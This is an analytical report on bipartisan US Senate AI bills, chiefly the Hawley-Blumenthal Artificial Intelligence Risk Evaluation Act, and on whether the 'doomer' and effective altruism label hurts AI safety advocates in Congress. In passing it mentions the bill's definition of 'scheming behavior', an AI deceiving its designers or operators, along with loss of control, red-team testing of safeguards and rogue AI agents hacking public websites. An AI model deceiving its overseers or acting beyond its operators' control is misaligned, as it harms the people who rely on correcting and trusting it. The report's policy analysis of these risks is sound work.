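# What Bipartisan Senate AI Bills Show About the Standing of AI Safety Advocates in Washington

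## The bills, their sponsors and the claim about safety advocates

Since 2023, people who worry that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm have pressed the US Congress to regulate the companies that build it. Critics and some allies think these advocates start at a disadvantage in Washington. Opponents call them "doomers," and much of their funding comes from donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose biggest backers included a fraudster.

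One bill does not fit that account well. On September 29, 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938, "the frontier bill"). It would set up a federal program to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The senators defined "scheming behavior" as an AI system's deception of the people who design or operate it, and they required the program to help Congress judge whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity." AI safety researchers commonly use both expressions, and Hawley could have left them out if he thought they were toxic.

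Neither senator mentioned scheming or extinction in his public statements about the bill. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Hawley talked about national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal about infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. A memo behind Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* did list "loss-of-control scenarios" beside weaponization by adversaries. A populist Republican was willing to legislate on the risks that safety advocates care about most while the White House was warning against AI regulation. This is somewhat less surprising than the bill's text alone would suggest, because he presented the bill to the public mainly on other grounds.

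### Effective altruism, AI safety and "doomer"

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) credits two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, with founding it. Some members later adopted longtermism, which in her account puts preventing existential disasters ahead of more immediate causes. They came to count rogue AI among these disasters, along with pandemics and nuclear war. The movement then attracted large donors, who have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, according to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the movement. She names Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried among the donors, and says Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest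 source.

Bankman-Fried did lasting damage to the name "effective altruism" (EA). His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Many people are reluctant to call themselves effective altruists because of the movement's funding links to him and FTX, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. Then, in 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as head of the company. The board's outside members all had EA connections, according to VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a columnist at the conservative site Townhall saw an attempt to shed the association while keeping the same donors and strategy.

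The AI safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits and funders whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. This includes loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Many people in the community have ties to EA, but many do not. Observers disagree about how coordinated the community is. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organizations and sees a movement directed from the top. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that it is more fragmented and less sinister than that. Shared language among hundreds of groups is poor evidence of coordination. A shared funder is better evidence of a connection, and opponents can easily point to it whether or not the groups coordinate.

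"Doomer" is opponents' dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most of the people now called doomers used to call themselves AI safety advocates, until groups worried about lesser harms than extinction also adopted that name. "AI safety" is therefore the broader term. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, brought "doomer" to a large audience in November 2025, about six weeks after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires, and cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

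Open Philanthropy answered that it supports nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Adelstein replied that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. I think his reply is more awkward for both sides. If he is right, EA money did not create the public's distrust, but a politician who responds to that distrust is not necessarily responding to safety advocates either.

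### What the claim amounts to

In this report, "the safety label" means the public association of AI safety advocates with EA and with predictions of doom. The claim being tested is that this label loses advocates access, sponsors or votes. Access means that lawmakers and their staff will meet the advocates and consider their ideas. Sponsors are members of Congress who will put their names on bills containing those ideas. Votes are those cast for the bills in committee and on the floor. The label could hurt advocates in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a senator might take a group's advice in private but refuse to sponsor its bill.

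The word "costs" implies that the same people with the same proposals would do better without the label, and nobody can run that experiment. The available evidence is less direct: the wording of the bills, where the wording came from, who signed on, how far each bill got and what its opponents said about it. Sacks's attack shows that someone close to the president thought the label worth using, but not that any senator changed course because of it.

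Early complaints were that advocates had too much access. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article on the movement's arrival in the capital, described a small army of EA adherents who dominated thinking about AI in the White House, Congress and the think tanks. The Daily Beast's headline used the verb "infiltrated," which also implies that they got in. These complaints are compatible with the claim that the label shuts advocates out if the publicity made congressional staff wary afterwards. But anyone who makes that claim has to explain how advocates gained so much influence under the same label.

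People can also distrust the movement without dismissing the risk. VentureBeat found people in AI policy who were deeply concerned about EA's billionaire funding and its influence in Washington, and some who granted that longer-term AI risks belong in the policy discussion. A lawmaker who held both views might well sponsor a bill on loss of control without working closely with the groups that focus on it. The bill would then be evidence that the ideas are acceptable, but fairly weak evidence of the advocates' standing.

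The label should hurt safety advocates most with Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* points out that conservative messengers carry the most weight while Trump is president and his party controls both chambers. It also quotes a critique accusing the safety movement of retaining Republican-connected lobbyists "to provide them cover" while its donors, staff and agenda stay overwhelmingly Democratic. If Republican senators believe that, their sponsorship should be hard to get, and Hawley's sponsorship of the frontier bill is better evidence of the advocates' standing than Blumenthal's.

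### Hawley and Blumenthal

Hawley is a populist Republican who distrusts large companies, including technology companies, and accepts regulation to restrain them. He chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. His interest in AI extends to rivalry with China. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's list of pending bills, includes one he sponsored to stop American developers from advancing AI in China.

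Hawley states his views most fully in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), an essay for The Free Press. The essay is about companies, though its title could also suit a safety advocate's warning about runaway machines. Hawley fears control by a "technocratic oligarchy" in Silicon Valley. He opens in Festus, Missouri, where voters threw out every incumbent council member on the ballot after the council approved a $6 billion data center. He calls AI a tool, neither a blessing nor a curse in itself, and discusses jobs, data centers and safety in turn. Under safety, he discusses only chatbots and children.

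On September 30, 2026, he also used a Senate hearing to call for new AI regulation and promote a coming bill on liability for attacks by AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. He is evidence that a Republican can take up these issues, but not a good guide to what the typical Republican senator will do.

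Blumenthal is a more conventional sponsor for such a bill. He wants technology companies to be legally liable when they misuse people's data, and he has argued that consumers need the power to sue because government enforcement is not enough, according to a July 2025 release from Senator Josh Hawley's office. He and Hawley released a joint framework for AI regulation in the previous Congress, well before the frontier bill. Both men were state attorneys general before they entered the Senate, and their AI bills reflect that background by relying heavily on lawsuits and penalties.

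### The 2025 bills

Hawley joined Democrats on five AI bills in 2025. For four of them, the dates, sponsors and committees below come from the official texts: U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the *GUARD Act* (2025), the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) and the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). The details for the fifth come from wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, and the list from Steptoe.

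| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors at introduction | Subject | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) | July 21, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | A right to sue companies that use personal data or copyrighted work without consent, including to train AI | Judiciary |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | September 29, 2025 | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Product liability for harm caused by AI systems | Judiciary |
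| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the frontier bill (S. 2938) | September 29, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing of the most advanced AI systems | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | October 28, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D), Britt (R), Warner (D), Murphy (D), Kelly (D) | Age checks for chatbots and a ban on AI companions for minors | Judiciary |
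| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | November 5, 2025 | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Quarterly reports by public companies and federal agencies on layoffs and hiring due to AI | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |

Only the frontier bill is mainly about the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. The others deal with harms to creators, consumers, children and workers, and Hawley had begun working with Democrats on those harms before he turned to frontier risk. He and Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI LEAD Act on the same day as the frontier bill, and its number comes just before the frontier bill's.

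The lists of sponsors grew at different rates. By December 10, 2025, the GUARD Act had twelve Senate sponsors, five of them Republicans, based on the names in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The frontier bill gained Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee, as a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

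### How a Senate bill advances or dies

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate normally refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* explains that the committee's chair has the main say over which bills get attention, and that committees do not formally consider every bill referred to them. To send a bill to the full Senate, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on the bill.

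The frontier bill went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Cruz was also negotiating a separate AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In September 2026 he told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the two sides had no agreement yet and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the November election and the start of the next Congress. A chair can also let a bill sit without giving a reason. This matters for the part of the claim about votes, because a bill stuck in committee has not been put to a vote.

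Solender (2026) notes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes on the Senate floor. Those votes are for cloture, the motion that ends debate. Neither party has 60 seats, so a bill that needs cloture must have support from both.

The Senate can pass a bill faster by unanimous consent, where a senator asks to pass it immediately and it passes if nobody objects. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried this on September 29, 2026, with another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz blocked it by objecting, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

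A senator can often object without coming to the floor by telling the party's leader in advance, which is called a hold. The Senate's standing rules do not formally recognize holds. Brookings' *The Difficulty of Reforming Senate Holds* explains that they work because the chamber depends on unanimous consent to schedule its business. The majority leader can overcome a hold with 60 votes, but the process can take a lot of floor time. Unless the bill matters a great deal to the leader and a supermajority of senators, the practical course is often to set it aside and encourage negotiations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate* (2014). One senator can therefore block only the faster route of unanimous consent, but that may be enough to stall a bill that is not a priority for the leader, even after a unanimous committee vote like the one the GUARD Act received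 in April 2026.

A bill that passes the Senate still has to pass the House in identical form and go to the president. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled in September 2026 that his chamber would not act on AI before the election, Solender reported, leaving only the lame-duck session. The 119th Congress, in which the senators introduced all five bills, ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

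## Three readings of the bills

A populist Republican's name on a frontier-risk bill can be read in three ways. On the low-harm reading, the safety label does advocates little harm. On the hidden-harm reading, the label does so much harm that advocates' ideas reach Congress only through people with no connection to them. On the own-reasons reading, Hawley and Blumenthal had reasons of their own, which would make the bills poor evidence about the label either way. The first two readings contradict each other. The third could be true alongside either, because it is about whether the bills are good evidence, not about how much harm the label does.

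### The low-cost reading

Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, a repost of an October 2025 article from the conservative magazine National Review, comes closest to arguing from the bills themselves. It describes the AI safety movement as a fast-growing political force with supporters across the spectrum, and cites Hawley's two September bills with Democrats as an example. Michael Kleinman, who handles US policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told the magazine that "a political realignment is happening right before our eyes" and called Trump's MAGA base a cornerstone of the movement. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes the same trend, complaining that more and more Republicans are echoing warnings that Democrats have made for years.

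Safety advocates were also pleased that the senators had diluted the ideas so little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit whose president co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so few organizations are more likely to be called "doomers." MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) says the bill "does not pull its punches." The bill lists nationalization among the options for preventing or managing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper treats this as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously.

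The rest of the argument depends on the coalition around the bills. In the summer of 2025, Trump's budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, union leaders, religious conservatives and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the moratorium's opponents. Hawley was one of the first lawmakers to demand its removal, according to Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Afterward, MacKenzie was optimistic that Congress could also pass safeguards of its own.

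A year later the same people were willing to appear at a safety group's event. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Future of Life Institute was organizing a "Pro-Human Assembly" for September 15, 2026. Sanders, Bannon, and the frontier bill's Republican cosponsor, Blackburn, were to take part. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the institute's Ben Cumming called AI "the only issue" that puts Bannon and Sanders on the same side as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. All four had endorsed the institute's declaration of AI priorities.

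The assembly is better evidence about the label than the Senate vote. The politicians who agreed to speak there could have found out who was running it, and they came anyway. The 99-1 vote was about who gets to regulate AI. Woolf quotes a letter from Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors who supported "American AI dominance" but objected to losing their states' powers. A senator could have voted with them without considering rogue AI.

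Even the assembly has two weaknesses as evidence. First, the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears, as The Philadelphia Inquirer notes. The organizers called the assembly "pro-human," and its speakers included a teachers' union president, an archbishop and a mother whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot. Second, Curi considers it far from settled whether such alliances will produce policy.

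Kleinman, Cumming and MacKenzie also work for groups that need the coalition to look strong, and they would probably call it strong even if the effective altruism label were hurting them. None of them addresses effective altruism directly in these remarks, so the full claim, that the bills show the label does little harm, is inferred from what they say about the bills and the coalition.

### The hidden-cost reading

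In early 2025, before any of the bills existed, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that safety advocates had lost their earlier standing. In 2023, politicians knew that they did not understand AI and were happy to hear from experts, who could add their own policy ideas to the briefing. By 2025, according to Leicht, those experts had reputations, and a congressional aide could find out with one search which side someone had taken on SB 1047, California's contested AI safety bill. Republicans associated safety with Biden-era regulation, while Democrats had never made it a priority. He concluded that safety policy was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not enough to pass when Democrats won.

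Effective altruism may be a liability on the left as well. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* repeats a former Biden official's remark to Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil." If so, Blumenthal also had something to lose from the association, and his sponsorship is harder to dismiss than his party affiliation might suggest.

Some advocates have responded by talking about other issues. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that tries to explain extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that the movement has to "take side roads to get to the destination," by which he meant joining forces with people worried about their children or about data centers. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, asks "humanists" to take over the leadership. Conservative critics see a more calculated effort. Wang (2026),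 in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the Stanford Review, alleges that effective altruists used a network of political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits to build public support for a slowdown.

Allies who come to AI bills through other issues may not share safety advocates' concerns, though. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt data center construction until Congress had made AI safe. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, compared how they presented the bill. Sanders talked at length about human extinction. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but about deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. Hashim called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. If that is also true of the coalition around Hawley, a long list of allies shows mainly that many people dislike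 AI companies.

Leicht wrote too early to discuss the Hawley-Blumenthal bills, and Hashim was discussing a different bill, so this reading is a reconstruction. On this reading, Hawley could take up loss of control because nobody would mistake him for an effective altruist and because he could present the bill as a restraint on Big Tech. The GUARD Act could leave committee by a vote of 22 to 0, as Townhall reports, because it was about children. The worst damage would be meetings that staff declined and proposals that no senator would sponsor, which would not show up in any list of bills.

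This last point is the reading's main strength, but it also makes the reading hard to test. Leicht's own argument also weakens the reading. He thought renaming would fail because Congress would notice if the head of "AI security" made the same requests as last year's head of "AI safety." The senators did not rename much, and any lobbyist can find safety researchers' own terms in the frontier bill. A defender can reply that the messenger matters more than the vocabulary, but that is a narrower claim than saying the ideas need a disguise.

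Leicht also grouped together several political liabilities. Some came from the advocates' reputations, but others came from the policies, which Republicans could call expensive, anti-growth and helpful to China. A bill could fail for those reasons even if its backers had never heard of effective altruism. Public opinion has also changed since Leicht described safety as a cause that polled well but won no votes. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centers, the result shows that AI now influences voters, but not that fear of losing control of it does.

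### The own-reasons reading

Republicans had reasons to campaign against Big Tech in 2025 without any prompting from safety advocates. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) describes Hawley as a possible 2028 presidential candidate who is betting that children's safety, fears about jobs and rising costs can turn his party against the industry. Other conservatives have similar concerns. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, urged Trump to listen to parents, religious Americans and workers, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. The institute's *AI Protections for Minors Will Help Us Beat China* traces the GUARD Act to stories of chatbots that coached teenagers to kill themselves. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure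 AI, told Woolf that the central issue for the right is the religious belief that God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them.

Analysts of AI politics tend to distinguish between these groups. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, treats the MAGA base and AI safety as separate tribes. He describes a "horseshoe coalition" against the state-law moratorium that put Bannon, Hawley and other populist Republicans alongside Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren. (He discloses that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder on the safety side, funds his employer.) Gage likewise separates AI Safety from AI Populists and MAGA Populists. Two AI Populist groups tried to defeat eleven candidates in the 2026 midterms, and all eleven lost. Political groups can pick races they expect to win, so this record may overstate their influence. It still gives politicians a reason to be tough on AI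 that does not depend on anyone's opinion of effective altruism.

Hacking by AI agents may also explain why the frontier bill got attention in 2026. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, citing swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked into public websites. Solender points out that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises, as they did on the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack. The hacking incidents cannot explain why the two senators introduced the bill, which they did a year earlier.

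Some events, however, do involve safety advocates. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a report that a resignation at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, largely motivated the AI safety bill that Klobuchar was negotiating with Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. If an insider's warning can bring two senior Republicans into negotiations, someone from AI safety still has influence in the Senate.

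The reporters and policy writers cited here explain why politicians act on AI, but they do not argue that the bills are uninformative about the label, so that step is also a reconstruction. This reading works best for the bills on children, jobs and liability. It works less well for the frontier bill, because a senator who cares about layoffs and chatbots has no obvious need for a clause on superintelligence. If he got that idea from safety advocates, they supplied some of his reasons for the bill.

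### How much one bill can prove

Each reading can explain the frontier bill, so the bill is evidence for one reading over another only if it was more likely to appear under that reading.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 50% chance that the label is a political liability. Suppose also that a bill like this one had a 30% chance of appearing if the label is a liability and a 40% chance if it is not. After seeing the bill, the probability that the label is not a liability is 40 / (40 + 30), or about 57%, only seven points higher than before.

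The result depends heavily on the 30%. If a damaging label would have given such a bill only a 5% chance of appearing, the same calculation gives 40 / (40 + 5), or about 89%. People who find the bill striking are in effect assuming a similarly low chance. That assumption is hard to defend, because Hawley often breaks with his party and it takes only one senator out of a hundred to introduce a bill. On the own-reasons reading, the two chances are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the bill should not change the undecided person's view at all.

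Hawley sponsored all five bills, so they are not independent evidence, and four of them are not mainly about frontier risk. Five independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as in the original example, would raise the probability from 50% to about 81%, but these bills don't justify an increase that large.

The frontier bill's failure to leave committee, like its introduction, is weak evidence about whether the label hurts a bill's chances, since most bills stall anyway. Suppose that the bill had a 90% chance of stalling if the label is harmful and an 80% chance if it is not. The stall would then lower the probability that the label is harmless from 57% to about 54%.

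### What each reading predicts

The bills can still be informative in the details on which the readings differ. The available evidence consists of the bills' text, the sources of their ideas, their progress, and how opponents attacked them.

| Evidence | Low-cost | Hidden-cost | Own-reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Safety terms appear in the bill and in the sponsors' public case for it | Safety ideas appear under other names, or only where voters will not see them | The sponsors' usual subjects dominate, with safety ideas as an addition |
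| Sources | Senators openly credit safety groups and researchers | Safety groups help in private, or through people without EA ties | Ideas come from hearings, parents, unions, the news and earlier bills |
| Progress | The bill does as well as similar bills without safety backing | The bill does worse than similar bills, because of who is associated with it | Committee chairs, the White House and industry decide, whoever backs the bill |
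| Attacks | Opponents ignore the label, or use it and lose no support by it | Opponents use the label and possible supporters back away | Opponents object to cost, delay and the race with China |

The evidence on the frontier bill is mixed. The bill's terms fit the low-cost reading, but the senators' public silence about scheming and extinction fits the hidden-cost reading. The wording should probably count for more in judging safety advocates' standing in Washington, because staff and lobbyists read bills closely. The silence is weak evidence that senators are embarrassed by the AI safety label, since a politician who wants to reach voters would talk about jobs in any case.

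Sources may be the most useful of the four, because the low-cost and hidden-cost readings lead to opposite expectations about whether senators will admit whom they consulted. A senator's open acknowledgment of a group with EA ties would be hard to explain if the association were very damaging politically. A missing acknowledgment would be weaker evidence, since senators seldom list everyone who helped with a bill.

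The GUARD Act left its committee, and the frontier bill did not. The hidden-cost reading predicts that difference, but so does the own-reasons reading, since the two bills went to different committees with different chairs. A fairer comparison would be with other bills before the Commerce Committee. Its chair, Cruz, was leading a chatbot bill of his own with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). A chair who prefers his own bills may leave a colleague's bill waiting, whatever he thinks of its supporters. The frontier bill may also face competition from newer proposals. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong by someone who works in AI safety, predicted that Congress might pass a bipartisan safety bill in its next session. The post lists seven proposals, not including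 the frontier bill.

The prediction in the last row is the easiest to misuse, because it is about the bills, while David Sacks and other Trump officials have attacked effective altruism in general. Reason's early criticism of the frontier bill objects to the cost for developers and the damage to American competitiveness, and it quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." It does not mention effective altruism. A supporter of the hidden-cost reading could answer that opponents didn't use the label because Hawley's sponsorship had hidden it so well. But if both an attack and the absence of one would confirm the reading, neither is evidence for it. To make the prediction testable, its supporters have to specify in advance what they expect to happen, such as opponents tying the frontier bill to effective altruism and a likely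 cosponsor staying away for that reason.

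## What the frontier bill would require, and which ideas it shares with AI safety research

The frontier bill is short, and nearly all of its main provisions are in two sections. Section 4 would put duties on the developers of the most advanced AI systems. Section 5 would have the Department of Energy test those systems and advise Congress on how to oversee them. Section 5 also contains the clauses on nationalization and existential threats, which would not bind anyone outside the government.

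### Duties for developers

The duties would apply to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an "advanced artificial intelligence system." The bill's official text defines this as a system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A data center performing 10^20 operations a second would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold.

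The definition does not depend on what a system can do or how many people use it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so some dangerous systems could stay below the computing threshold. The secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

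A covered developer would have to take part in the testing program and give the secretary, on request, whatever the program needs. This may include the system's code, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Nobody could deploy a system without complying, and deployment covers selling the system, giving outsiders access to it and publishing it as open source.

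The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet. A developer that hands over what the secretary requests and takes part in the program could release a model that did badly on every test. Some of the launch coverage nevertheless described the program as government approval. The article in Reason said developers would submit their models for "testing and approval," and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* said a model must meet safety criteria.

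Officials would still have some leverage. The senators did not define "participate," and they set no deadline for finishing a test. An official who wanted to hold up a release could keep asking for material, or insist that a developer has not participated until the testing is over. So although the bill has no approval step, Dean Ball's description of it as a "veto point" is more reasonable than it first appears. A developer could, however, challenge that kind of veto in court.

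Breaking either rule carries a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company that released a model on July 1, 2026, without complying and kept it on the market through September 30 would owe at least $92 million for the 92 days. If its revenue over those three months were $10 billion, the minimum fine would be about 0.9% of revenue.

It seems doubtful that the minimum fine would hurt the largest companies or stop them from treating it as a cost of doing business, although Biometric Update expects the fine to do both. In this example, a new model that raised the company's sales by 2% would bring in $200 million, more than twice the fine. But the senators set no maximum and did not say how to set a fine above the minimum. A fine of $1 million a day could put a small company out of business.

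### Duties for the Energy Department

The department would have 90 days to set up the program. Its staff would offer standardized and classified tests to estimate how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident." Red teams, testers who act as attackers, would try to get around the system's safeguards using methods at least as good as those expected in the real world. Outside assessors would run their own tests where feasible. The department would give each participating developer a report on the risks found and recommend ways to contain them.

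If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." The bill would not give officials the power to take over a company.

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously. The sponsors had already called for licensing in their 2023 framework. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

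The timetable is tight. If the department used all 90 days to set up the program, it would have 270 days left to test systems, analyze the results and write the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) warned, about a different proposal, that metrics for loss of control did not yet exist and that the necessary testing system would take years to build. The bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted. That blog called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because developers would have to supply information or pay, and it predicted that active regulation would follow. Given the contents of the 360-day plan, the sponsors seem to have wanted such regulation.

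The Trump administration has since adopted part of the idea on a voluntary basis. A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models. Officials would identify those models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in the September 2026 letter that Solender obtained. By then the White House and the senators agreed that the government should have access to frontier models, but they disagreed about whether access should be mandatory and about testing for dangers other than hacking.

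### The earlier bills behind the text

A widely used term that appears in both the bill and a safety paper is weak evidence of borrowing. A shared unusual phrase is better evidence, but it shows only which text the drafters probably worked from, not who gave it to them.

By this standard, the bill's main model is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced in the Senate in December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. In both bills, to deploy a system means to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it outside the developer's custody, and a developer includes someone who takes "steps to initiate a training run." Both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Both also include a fine of $1 million a day, which was the maximum in Romney's bill but is the minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's.

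Romney's bill was stricter about releases. A new office in the Commerce Department could have forbidden a company to deploy a model that posed serious risks that had not been sufficiently mitigated, and anyone who knowingly defied the ban could have gone to prison for up to ten years. However, the office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, because the sponsors explicitly ruled out requiring any others.

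Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence are all missing from Romney's bill. If Hawley and Blumenthal's staff worked from it, as the matching definitions suggest, someone decided to add those subjects. This is the best evidence in the text that the safety ideas were included deliberately, and it counts somewhat against the hidden-cost reading.

Some of the same ideas had appeared in an earlier bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, which Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia published on his website. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) dates it to July 2024. The bill would have had the department study AI's ability to deceive a human operator and to act on its own "in ways that conflict with human intentions." It also defined "alignment," the branch of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. These clauses were a small part of a large plan to promote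 AI in science, so they probably attracted little notice. They show that a senator put safety researchers' concerns into an Energy Department bill more than a year before Hawley did.

| Bill | Agency | Risks to assess | Power to block a release | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (July 2024) | Energy | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of public trust, deception of operators, autonomous action against human intentions | None | $2.4 billion a year for five years |
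| Romney's bill (December 2024) | Commerce | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Yes, after a review | $50 million |
| The frontier bill (September 2025) | Energy | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition, labor markets | Only if the developer does not comply | None |

The sponsors do not seem to have modeled their bill on the text that safety advocates had offered Congress. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, published the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) and invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of it. It called for permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers. It also sorted AI systems into tiers by how dangerous they were, as the blogger Zvi explained in *RTFB*. A revised version (Center for AI Policy, 2025) exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion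 on training and required independent audits for a permit. The frontier bill has no tiers, permits or emergency powers, and it includes licensing and hardware monitoring only as subjects for the 360-day plan.

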